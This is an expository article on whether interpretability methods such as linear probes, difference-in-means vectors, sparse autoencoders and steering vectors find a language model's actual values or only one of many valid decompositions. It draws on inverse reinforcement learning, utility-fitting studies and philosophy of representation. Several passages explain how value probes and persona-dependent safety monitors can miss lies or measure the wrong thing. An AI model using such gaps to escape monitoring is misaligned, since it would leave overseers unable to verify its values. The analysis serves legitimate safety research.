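# Whether interpretability finds a language model's values or one of many valid decompositions

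## What value directions are and what is in dispute

A value direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers associate with a value, preference or character trait, such as honesty, benevolence or a liking for power. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside a trained neural network. Researchers find these directions by comparing the numbers a model computes on different texts. They then measure where a new text falls along a direction, or push the model's numbers along it to change what the model writes.

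Researchers disagree about what success at either task shows. Some think it means discovering something in the model that can properly be called a value. Others think it means constructing one of many workable descriptions, and that a different method, set of texts or list of values would have led to another that works about as well.

### Activations and directions

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a vector called the residual stream connects the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream equals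 the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Most work on value directions uses this vector as it is after one chosen layer.

If a model's activations had only three numbers, the last token of a reply might have the activation (3, −1, 2). A direction is a line through this three-dimensional space, written as an arrow of length 1, such as (0.6, 0, 0.8). Projecting the activation onto the direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results: 3 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. In a real model, the sum has thousands of terms. If honest replies mostly have high projections and dishonest replies low ones, the arrow is a candidate for an honesty direction.

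A value may not correspond to a straight line. The assumption that it does is a case of the linear representation hypothesis. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) state the hypothesis that an activation is roughly a sum of fixed directions, one for each property of the text, each multiplied by how strongly the text has that property. These properties, usually called features, may outnumber the entries in the activation. In that case, their directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so a measurement along one also picks up a little of the others. This overlapping storage is called superposition.

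Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. They say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the model's computation makes one set of axes special.

### How researchers obtain a direction

To train a **linear probe**, the researcher collects activations x and gives each one a label (honest or dishonest) or a score (degree of honesty). The researcher then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b comes as close as possible to the label or score. The weights w are the direction.

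**Difference in means.** Here the researcher sorts texts into two sets and subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = (average activation on texts with the property) − (average activation on texts without it)

If honest replies average (4, 1, 2) and dishonest ones (1, 1, −2), the difference is (3, 0, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the arrow (0.6, 0, 0.8) from above.

A probe and a difference in means can disagree even when computed from the same activations and labels. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the difference in means ignores how much the texts within each set vary, whereas a probe that separates the sets well has to allow for that variation. The classical way to allow for it is the Fisher discriminant, w ∝ Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance (the pattern of spread) within the sets. Suppose that in the toy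 model the three numbers vary independently within each set, the first with a variance of 1 and the third with a variance of 16, perhaps because the third also rises with the length of the reply. The discriminant is then (3/1, 0, 4/16), or (3, 0, 0.25), which lies almost along the first axis, about 48 degrees from the difference in means. Both directions are valid, since the discriminant is the direction that best separates the sets and the difference in means is how they differ on average.

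A direction becomes a **steering vector** when the researcher adds it to the activations as the model runs, replacing x by x + c·v, where c sets the strength. With c = 2, the toy activation (3, −1, 2) becomes (4.2, −1, 3.6), and its projection rises from 3.4 to 5.4. The vector can come from a probe, a difference in means or any other source. A strong push disturbs more than its target, so a fair comparison between two vectors has to hold the disturbance constant. Sadeghi and Becker do this by measuring how much each push changes the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences.

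**Sparse autoencoder.** This tool needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, an encoder turns the activation x into a long list of strengths f₁, f₂, …, none of them negative and most of them zero. A decoder then forms the reconstruction x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂, … are the learned directions. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average over many activations:

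‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the other term penalises using many entries or using them strongly. The researcher chooses both the relative weight of the two terms, λ, and the size of the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on a single layer of one model, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million entries.

A latent is one entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each input. Templeton and colleagues call these entries "features". Shi and colleagues avoid the word because the method is meant to establish that the entries match the model's own features. Someone names each latent after looking at the texts on which it is strongest. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents may replace a single one, which is called feature splitting.

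### Three senses of "value direction"

The phrase covers at least three different things, and honesty shows how far apart they are.

A *topic direction* for honesty would give a high score to text about honesty, such as an encyclopedia article on the history of the oath, even if every date in the article were false. An *expression direction* should give a high score to honest text, such as a reply telling a user that a cherished business plan will lose money, even if the word "honesty" never appears. An *evaluative direction* encodes how favourable a task is to the model. It is not specifically about honesty, since it would also rank crosswords against tax returns. A preference for honest tasks would show up in it only as a tendency for those tasks, such as writing an accurate product description, to score higher than dishonest ones, such as writing fake customer reviews.

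Whether a researcher finds a direction for expressing a value or for evaluating things depends largely on what data they compare. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studies expression. A model answers thousands of user queries, and another model judges which answers express a given value. The researchers then subtract the average activation of the answers that don't express the value from the average of those that do. Researchers call the result a value vector. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studies evaluation. The model chooses between pairs of tasks, and the researchers fit a utility to each task to make those choices as likely as possible. They then train a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations, and use the probe's weights as the preference vector. To distinguish evaluation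 from description, the paper gives the example of an ice cream, which a model may represent as good (an evaluation) or as cold (a description).

The senses are easy to confuse, and confusing them can lead to serious errors. Templeton and colleagues report some latents that they connect with lying and deception, but they warn against reading much into the mere existence of these latents, because a model can know about lies, or be capable of lying, without actually lying. The senses are also harder to separate in practice than in the examples. People who write honestly often mention honesty, so a set of honest texts may yield a mixture of topic and expression.

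It can be hard to tell whose evaluation a model is representing. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) build a vector for good and bad states by contrasting first-person passages about states such as contentment and relief with passages about states such as distress and dread. They then have to ask whether the resulting state applies to the thing described or to the model. Gilg and colleagues define favourableness relative to the model in its current context, because the same model may choose differently when instructed to play a villain than in its default role as an assistant. Researchers call such a character a persona.

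*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) uses "value" in a different sense from the one discussed here. It uses the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the likelihood that the current course of action will reach its goal. A model well on its way to completing a fraud would have high value in that sense.

### Existence and uniqueness

An existence claim about a value direction is that projections onto some direction predict the value-related score and that steering along it shifts the corresponding behaviour. One example is enough to establish this. A uniqueness claim is that this direction, apart from its length, is the one the model's own computation uses, which requires ruling out other candidate directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that work on steering tends to slide from the existence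 claim to the uniqueness claim. A vector that changes outputs as intended does not by itself show which internal direction is responsible for the trait, and saying that the vector *represents* honesty presupposes that it is the only direction causing it.

A direction that predicts and steers well could be like either the equator or the Greenwich meridian. The Earth's rotation fixes the equator, while the zero meridian runs through Greenwich because a conference in 1884 agreed that it should. In interpretability terms, only the equator is privileged. Both lines help to locate a ship, so using them successfully doesn't show which one is privileged.

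Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, separating six levels of claim about a feature: (1) it is present in the activations; (2) it is readable, meaning that a decoder of a stated kind can recover it accurately; (3) its direction is identified, meaning that the data determine it up to order, sign and scale; (4) a reconstruction can replace the original activation without changing what the model does; (5) intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway; and (6) an explanation based on the feature predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Each level does not necessarily include the ones before it. A property can be readable while its direction remains unidentified, and a researcher who has recovered the direction still has to find out how the network uses it. An existence claim requires readability and some effect of intervention. The uniqueness claim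 also requires identification, and the identified direction must be the one the network uses.

Sparse autoencoders raise the same question for a whole dictionary at once. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the hope that the method would find a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete list of the smallest meaningful pieces. Accurate reconstruction alone cannot identify such a set. For example, the activation (4, 0, 2) equals both 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) and 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (1, 0, 1). Both decompositions are exact and use two directions, so choosing between them requires some other criterion, such as the penalty, the rest of the data or how later layers use the activation.

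How much of this matters depends on how the direction will be used. For monitoring, an existence claim may be enough, provided the monitored texts resemble those used to find the direction. Otherwise, the probe can fail. If the honest examples happened to be hesitant in tone, for instance, a probe could score well by detecting hesitancy, and it would then miss a lie told hesitantly. Gilg and colleagues worry that what a direction encodes may also shift with the persona, so that a safety monitor trained on the assistant would measure something else when the model plays another part.

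Editing requires more evidence. Someone who deletes a direction to remove a tendency needs evidence that the model has no other route to the same behaviour, and that the direction did not also encode something worth keeping. Sadeghi and Becker also stress that detecting a concept and changing it may require different directions, so a direction that works well for monitoring may not work for editing.

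Certification requires the strongest evidence because it usually involves a claim of absence, such as the claim that a model does not favour power over the people it serves. A low score on one of many workable directions cannot support that claim. Nor can the failure of a linear probe, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot use. In an example from Shi and colleagues, two independent, equally common properties share a single number, which one raises by 1 and the other lowers by 1. A linear formula can account for at most half of the variation in either property, but a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers both almost perfectly when the properties are rare.

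### Where the researcher's choices enter

Any reported value direction depends on a method, on data and on a list of values.

The method involves more than the choice of tool. Sadeghi and Becker take the activation at the last token of a text, while Han and colleagues average over every token of a reply. Berg and Kaiser average over a passage, then remove from their vector the ten most prominent patterns of variation in neutral text. Each of these choices is defensible, and each can change the resulting direction. *Steering Geometry* (2026) makes very different steering methods comparable by defining a method's value direction as the average shift the method produces in the activations at a given layer. Under that definition, every method has its own direction for benevolence, and how closely those directions agree can be measured.

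To get their data, some researchers sort replies from real conversations, and others write matched pairs. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), for instance, builds steering vectors from pairs of candidate responses in which only one strongly expresses a value. With either kind of data, a direction recovered from a finite set of contrasts may be contaminated by other factors that happen to occur alongside the target, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. Sparse autoencoders use no labels but have the same problem. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always appear together in the training activations, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

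The list of values is the easiest choice to overlook because researchers make it before any computation starts. Han and colleagues take ten values, including benevolence, power and tradition, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. *Steering Geometry* uses twenty from the same line of research. A study that starts with ten named values will produce ten vectors, whether or not the model divides values that way. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers name the latents only after training, and they still have to decide which ones count as values. Gilg and colleagues start from the model's choices, so they need no list of values, but they do need a pool of tasks for it to choose among. Their pool has 6,000 tasks, including mathematics problems, everyday chat requests and harmful requests. The preference vector is first of all a summary of what the model chose from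 that pool.

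## What would count as finding a value

Choices are natural evidence of what someone values, and the preference vector of Gilg and colleagues is based on them. But very different values can produce exactly the same choices, so anyone who hopes to find a value inside a model has to say what would count as finding one, beyond predicting the model's behavior well.

### Many values fit the same behaviour

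Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The reward function gives each situation a number for how good it is for the agent. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions would make a given policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, optimal. Oh derives the condition in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It uses V(s), the total reward the agent can expect from situation s onwards if it follows the policy. The policy is optimal if, in every situation, the average V of the situations its action could lead to is at least as high as for any other action.

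Many reward functions meet this condition. If all rewards are zero, every V is zero and any behaviour is optimal. A less trivial example is an agent that can move freely between rooms A, B and C, and always goes to C. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three rooms explain this, but so do 0, −1000 and 2. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it finds B nearly as good as C or catastrophic.

More observation would help. For example, one could lock room C and watch where the agent goes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that favour better options without always taking the best one. They prove that one can determine such an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it pursue that reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience.

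Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more observation of an agent's behaviour may never settle what its preferences are. Real agents make systematic mistakes, so an explanation of their behaviour has two unknowns: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that, for any policy, every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output π.

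Suppose a model always criticises a user's bad business plan when it could have praised it. Three of the decompositions in the paper, fitted to this case, look like this:

| System | Reward for criticising | Reward for praising | Rule for acting | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of R | 1 | 0 | Take the action with the highest reward | Criticises |
| Minimiser of −R | −1 | 0 | Take the action with the lowest reward | Criticises |
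| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Always criticise | Criticises |

If R also gives a reward of 1 to whatever the model does in every other situation, and the habit covers those situations too, the three systems never differ in behaviour. But a developer who trained a more competent model to maximise the inferred rewards would get different results from each. The maximiser's rewards would produce a candid model, the minimiser's a flatterer, and the habit's a model with no particular inclination. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, without assumptions about the planner, for any policy there is a reward function that fits the observations and makes the policy's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

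Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either. Simplicity here is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Going from a maximiser of R to a minimiser of −R takes only two changes of sign, so the two are about equally simple. The program for the habit is little longer than the one for the policy itself. A realistic account of a person is probably longer than any of these, since it has to detail that person's biases, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The argument that the realistic account is longer is qualitative, and it concerns people, not language models. The conclusion is that inferring a reward requires "normative assumptions" about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which observation alone cannot supply.

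### What looking inside can add

Researchers can inspect and change every number inside a language model. In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three things one might know about a system: what it outputs for every input, what algorithm it runs, and which parts of the algorithm are its beliefs, its preferences and so on. Inspecting a system's internals reveals the algorithm but not which parts to label as beliefs or preferences, and several sets of labels can fit the same algorithm.

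In the business-plan example, inspection could expose the habit, because a system that never computes a score for its options has no score to change. Raising the maximiser's stored score for praising from 0 to 2 would make it start praising, and lowering the minimiser's to −2 would have the same effect. These experiments would show that a score exists and whether the system picks the highest or the lowest. They would not show whether the minimiser hates candour and chooses it anyway, or likes candour and stores the score with a minus sign. Nearly everyone would take the second reading, on the mild normative assumption that the system is competent at getting what it wants.

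Other assumptions are harder to accept without argument. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, it could have a preference for first options or a flaw in how it acts on its preferences. The tendency is in the algorithm either way, so finding it there doesn't show which reading is right. Armstrong suggests adding assumptions from the ordinary concept of a preference, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. Each assumption rules out some labellings, but the researcher has to supply it.

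### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, developed the procedure that Gilg and colleagues later applied to tasks. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak or an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers vary, they repeated most questions ten times and presented each pair in both orders.

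They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns its argument into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has mean 1, y has mean 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

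The predictions depend only on the fraction. Adding 10 to both means leaves it at 1, and so does doubling both means and both standard deviations, because the top and bottom of the fraction double together. The choices therefore determine the utilities only up to scale and shift, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A utility of zero has no special meaning, and a positive utility shows only that the model ranks the outcome above others, not that it regards the outcome as good. This doesn't affect a direction trained on the utilities, since shifting them changes only the constant in the linear formula, and rescaling them changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction. The relative spacing of the utilities, however, depends on the assumption of bell-shaped noise, which is used to turn choice frequencies into distances. The order of preference alone would allow any stretching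 that keeps the order, and a probe trained on differently stretched utilities could point in a different direction.

A single set of utilities may not fit a model's choices well. For example, a model could prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. If it chose at random between the options in each pair, a quarter of all triples would form such a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues found that this share fell steeply with model scale, to below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also expressed more decisive preferences, and fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations, and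 in larger models the probes were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models. The results rule out haphazard answers, but they don't distinguish between the three systems in the table, which would all make coherent choices. A habit of preferring whichever outcome saves more lives would also produce no cycles. The open-ended questions and the probes are better evidence for a real evaluation, because the same ranking appears there without the model being asked to choose a letter.

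### When the question changes the answer

The most disputed finding in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced this kind of result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale without a midpoint, and again on a five-point scale with one. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale it answered "No preference" for every pair.

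In the same paper, Khan and colleagues report unstable answers from five models on other questions. Reversing the order of the answer options in an opinion survey, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Requiring models to give reasons before rating cover letters written to express different cultural values significantly changed the ratings on three of six cultural dimensions. Khan and colleagues conclude that models mostly construct such responses to suit the question, and that it is a mistake to read them as stable inner preferences.

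*Utility Engineering* had anticipated part of this. Its appendices test GPT-4o and a smaller version of it on questions in seven languages and on questions with typos, different wordings and different option labels. The fitted utilities correlate strongly throughout. Some models also answer "A" to some pairs regardless of the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the format doesn't allow it, and support the interpretation by showing that the utilities fit better when answers are averaged over both orders. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they assign the habit to the planner rather than the reward.

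That doesn't fully answer the objection, because all these variations keep the forced choice, which Khan and colleagues changed. A fixation on one letter can't explain the hierarchy either, because it still appeared on the four-point scale when Khan and colleagues compared each pair in both directions. Two explanations remain. GPT-4o may have a weak preference that an egalitarian answer masks when one is available, or it may have no preference about nationality, and the forced choice picks up some incidental association with the names of countries. Khan and colleagues measured average ratings, not exchange rates, and they say that preferences may be stable in narrower circumstances. Their result is a strong reason to distrust the exchange rates as a measure of what GPT-4o values, but it doesn't show that all 500 fitted utilities are artefacts.

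One way to make progress is to test whether a model's preferences affect its behavior when nobody is asking about them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tests whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer, in experiments also described in the post *Do LLMs Have Desires*. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, then gave the models writing tasks, such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts, framed as competitions. Success would bring about an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three AI judges compared the results. No model wrote reliably better for an outcome it preferred on any of the four tasks, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no improvement over a prompt with nothing at stake.

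The controls make this result hard to dismiss. The models wrote better when told to make a maximum effort, so they had room to improve. They wrote worse when the outcomes included things like research into bioweapons, so they had registered the stakes. A commenter suggested that they might have recognised the scenarios as fake, but then the harmful outcomes should have had less effect too. The researchers infer that the fitted utilities are not desires, and that alarming ones are probably not a safety concern. This goes too far, because a preference could decide which option a model takes without affecting how hard it tries. Such a preference could still lead an agent to do damage when choosing between two suppliers, for example. The experiment also varied the reward for a task, not the task itself, so it doesn't directly test the preferences between tasks that Gilg and colleagues measure.

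### Standards for an inner state

Philosophers have proposed standards for when an internal state represents something, mostly with facts or beliefs in mind. The table applies them to a direction that might represent valuing honesty. "Score" means an activation's projection onto that direction. The last row adds a different kind of requirement, drawn from work on evaluation and desire.

| Standard | What passing would look like | What failing would look like |
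|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding) | The score predicts how strongly the model favours honest replies, on new texts | The score predicts this no better than the wording of the replies does |
| Use (Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein) | Changing the score changes which reply the model chooses | A probe can read the score, but erasing it leaves the choices as they were |
| Possible misrepresentation (Harding) | A disguised piece of flattery gets a high score, and the model chooses it for that reason | Whatever scores highest counts as preferred by definition, so no score could be wrong |
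| Accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Scores match the model's choices in formats that played no part in the fitting | Scores match only forced choices between A and B |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Paraphrases of a reply get nearly the same score | Rewording the replies reverses their ranking |
| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | One direction works for medical advice, business plans and fiction | Each topic needs a direction of its own |
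| Evaluation (Butlin) | The score for an unchanged reply falls when the model comes to prefer lying | The score stays where it was |

Harding proposed the first three standards in 2023 for research on language processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates the requirement of use, which is that the system must use the information in its activations to perform a particular task. *Use and usability* (2026) supports this requirement by arguing that a state that cannot influence the rest of the system plays no part in producing behaviour and so cannot help to explain it, however easily an outsider can decode the state. The paper is mainly about brain areas, but the argument applies equally to information in a transformer that no later layer reads.

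Because Harding's standard ties use to a task, the same state could represent a model's preference in one task but not in another. If the incentive experiments are right, a model might use a utility when choosing between two options and ignore it when writing an essay. *Representation in large language models* regards this relativity as acceptable for Harding's purposes but best avoided in a general account. It seems a real problem for values, since by "value" people usually mean something that carries over from one activity to another.

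Misrepresentation is the most contested standard. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain why a system succeeds, and misrepresentation why it fails. *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone, and leaves misrepresentation off its list. The standard is also difficult to apply to values, because there is no outside fact that a preference could misrepresent. The table's example of disguised flattery avoids this problem by comparing one of the model's choices with its others, since the model would reject the same reply if someone pointed out the flattery. *Use and usability* shows that what counts as an error still depends on assumptions about the system's task, or about the format in which it can use information. If only linearly readable information counts as usable, even the best linear decoder makes mistakes that a more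 flexible one might avoid.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that it is difficult to measure a model's beliefs by its behaviour. Researchers can offer a person bets to find out how likely they think something is, but a language model cannot collect its winnings, and it is unclear whether it would want them. Because researchers have nearly perfect access to a model's internals, Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking there for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set out four standards that such a state can meet to varying degrees, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

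Two of the four, accuracy and coherence, work differently for values. A belief is accurate if it agrees with the world, which researchers can check independently, but a value can only be compared with the model's choices, which Khan and colleagues found vary with the format. Coherence is too easy to satisfy if it only means an absence of cycles. A projection gives every option a single number, and ranking options by a number never produces a cycle, so even a random direction would pass. The test has to be one a projection could fail, such as whether scores are consistent across paraphrases, or whether a gamble's score lies between the scores of its possible results.

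A direction could meet all of Harding's standards for representing honesty and still have nothing to do with valuing honesty. A model playing a con artist needs to represent which replies are honest so that it can avoid them. That representation carries information about honesty, the model uses it, and it can be mistaken. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher and co-author of Gilg and colleagues' study, works on what more valuing requires. In the abstract of "Directive Content", listed on PhilPeople, Butlin distinguishes a representation that describes an action as having a certain value from one that instructs the system to perform it. In the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what features a state needs to represent things as good or bad, to be obtained or avoided. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report that Butlin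 supervised, paraphrases the content of such a state as "how much do i want this?"

Gilg and colleagues turn the idea into three conditions. The state must predict what the model prefers, it must respond differently to an item when the model's evaluation of that item changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses. The con artist's honesty direction would fail the second condition, because switching the model from con artist to honest adviser changes which replies it prefers to give but not which replies are honest.

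On some accounts, even these conditions are not enough for desire. According to the abstract of Butlin's chapter "Desire in AI", chatbots seem to express desires, and forms of learning like those used to train many AI systems are linked to desire in people and animals. The chapter weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to such systems, and uses AI to test proposed conditions for desire as much as it uses those conditions to assess AI. A demanding test of a value direction would be whether its score guides the model to the same end by unfamiliar means. A model that valued honesty in this sense would correct a misleading chart it had drawn, even if all the examples used to find the direction were spoken lies. If the score changed only for sentences like those examples, it would be closer to a trained reflex.

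### One inner state or several good descriptions

None of these standards requires that only one direction meet them. Whether that matters depends on what one takes a value to be.

A realist holds that beliefs and desires are particular inner states that cause behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended a strong version of this view for human minds. On the realist view, saying that a model values honesty means that some state inside it has honesty as its content and causes its honest replies. A researcher can predict every choice the model makes and still be wrong about which state that is.

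Daniel Dennett's essay "Real Patterns" (1991) offers an alternative. It counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing the data point by point. The essay's example is a row of alternating black and white squares made of dots, with a random share of the dots in the wrong colour. "Alternating squares, with some noise" is a good description even though it gets those dots wrong. Another observer might also save space by describing the same dots as a different pattern with a different amount of noise. Dennett thinks that attributions of belief and desire work the same way. Two systems of attribution could each predict a person well but fail on different occasions, with no deeper fact to decide which gives the person's real beliefs. His view still rules out most descriptions, because they save no space, and some of the rest save much more than others.

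Suppose that two directions predict a model's choices equally well. In a toy model whose activations are three numbers, for example, the first and third might rise together in every text tested, so that (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give identical predictions. The realist would say that at most one of these directions is the value itself, unless the value consists of both together, and would look for texts or interventions that separate them. If later layers use only the first number, steering along the third will not change the model's choices, so the realist can rule out the third direction.

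Dennett could accept that result, because the effects of interventions are more data, and a description that also predicts them is a better one. The two views disagree only if both directions steer the model equally well and keep predicting equally well in new situations. The realist would then look for a common cause upstream, or for a larger state that each direction partly captures. For Dennett, there doesn't have to be anything more to find, and a researcher could choose the direction whose errors are more tolerable for their purpose.

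The disagreement also affects what a failed search would mean. One reader of Armstrong's post asked what would follow if preferences were something observers infer from a system's variables and the system itself never computes. For a realist, a thorough search that found no inner state for favouring power would be evidence that the model has no such value. On Dennett's view, the pattern could exist in the model's conduct as a whole without a corresponding direction in its activations, so failing to find one would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the value.

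## Mathematical results on whether a decomposition is unique

Whether several directions could fit one model equally well is partly a mathematical question. Some theorems show that more than one answer always fits, and others give conditions under which only one does. The theorems differ in what they hold fixed, and some concern every model that could have produced the same behaviour rather than the model a researcher is studying.

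### Rotating the residual stream

As noted in the first section, one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what a model does. For example, suppose a later layer reads the activation h = (3, 1) with the weights w = (1, 2), computing 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Rotating both by 90 degrees, which sends any pair (a, b) to (−b, a), changes h to (−1, 3) and w to (−2, 1). The layer then computes (−1) × (−2) + 3 × 1, which is still 5.

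The same works for any rotation R. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that the stream holds Rh instead of h. Replace every matrix W that reads from it with WR⁻¹. Then

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

and every later step receives what it received before. The first number in the activation was 3 and is now −1, so it had no meaning of its own.

Normalisation complicates this slightly. Before a layer reads the stream, Llama and Qwen models divide the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiply each entry by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division because it doesn't change the vector's length. The gains do depend on the axes, but multiplying them into the matrix that reads the result makes the symmetry exact.

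Neurons break the rotational symmetry. A common type, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating (3, −1) counterclockwise by 90 degrees first gives (1, 3), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (3, −1). Since the two results differ, the computation singles out the neurons as axes, but this doesn't establish whether they are meaningful units.

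Training can also distinguish some axes of the residual stream from others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) discussed evidence that individual coordinates are special in practice, though in theory they should be arbitrary. They ruled out normalisation and rounding as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Adam scales each weight's updates by the size of that weight's recent gradients, which depends on the axes. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) draws the same distinction for a simpler model, a product of two matrices, where ordinary gradient descent and an algorithm called Muon respect the rotational symmetry but Adam doesn't. Special coordinates of this kind are a by-product of training and give no reason to expect honesty, or any other value, to lie along one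 of them.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that independently trained small transformers differ by a rotation that is close to uniformly random. After fitting a single rotation to one batch of activations, McCann could transfer sparse autoencoder dictionaries and steering vectors between models without retraining. Directions are therefore more reproducible than coordinates, at least in models of up to about 70 million parameters. But this doesn't show that the directions are unique, because a rotation that matches up two models' activations gives every direction in one model a counterpart in the other, including a direction that mixes honesty with the length of the reply.

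For a single finished model, the rotation argument shows that the individual numbers in a vector can't be interpreted on their own, but it doesn't show that the model has a second honesty direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath use a general form of the argument in an appendix, replacing R with any invertible matrix, to argue that infinitely many pairs of weights and steering vectors produce the same behaviour. But these pairs all describe the same model in different axes, and the steering vector has the same effect on every layer that receives it.

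### Stretching the axes changes the angles

An invertible matrix can stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching changes angles. Researchers usually compare two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) is 1/√2, or 0.71. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 2 turns the vectors into (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the cosine rises to 4/(2√5), or 0.89. If every layer that reads the first number halves its weight on it, the layers compute the same results as before. The stretch can also change a right angle, since the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, −1) goes from 0 to 0.6.

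Stretching the axes can also change the angle between a probe and a steering vector, because it affects them in opposite ways. A steering vector is added to the activation, so it stretches with the axes. A probe's weights multiply the activation, so they have to shrink to give the same score. If both vectors are (1, 1), their cosine is 1. Doubling the first axis changes the steering vector to (2, 1) and the probe to (0.5, 1), which lowers their cosine to 0.8. Their dot product is still 2. It is safer to report than the angle because it measures how much adding the steering vector changes the probe's score.

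In a real transformer, normalisation limits this freedom. It divides activations by their Euclidean length, which a stretch changes, so the model's computation depends on Euclidean geometry. But that doesn't make Euclidean geometry the right way to measure how similar two concepts are.

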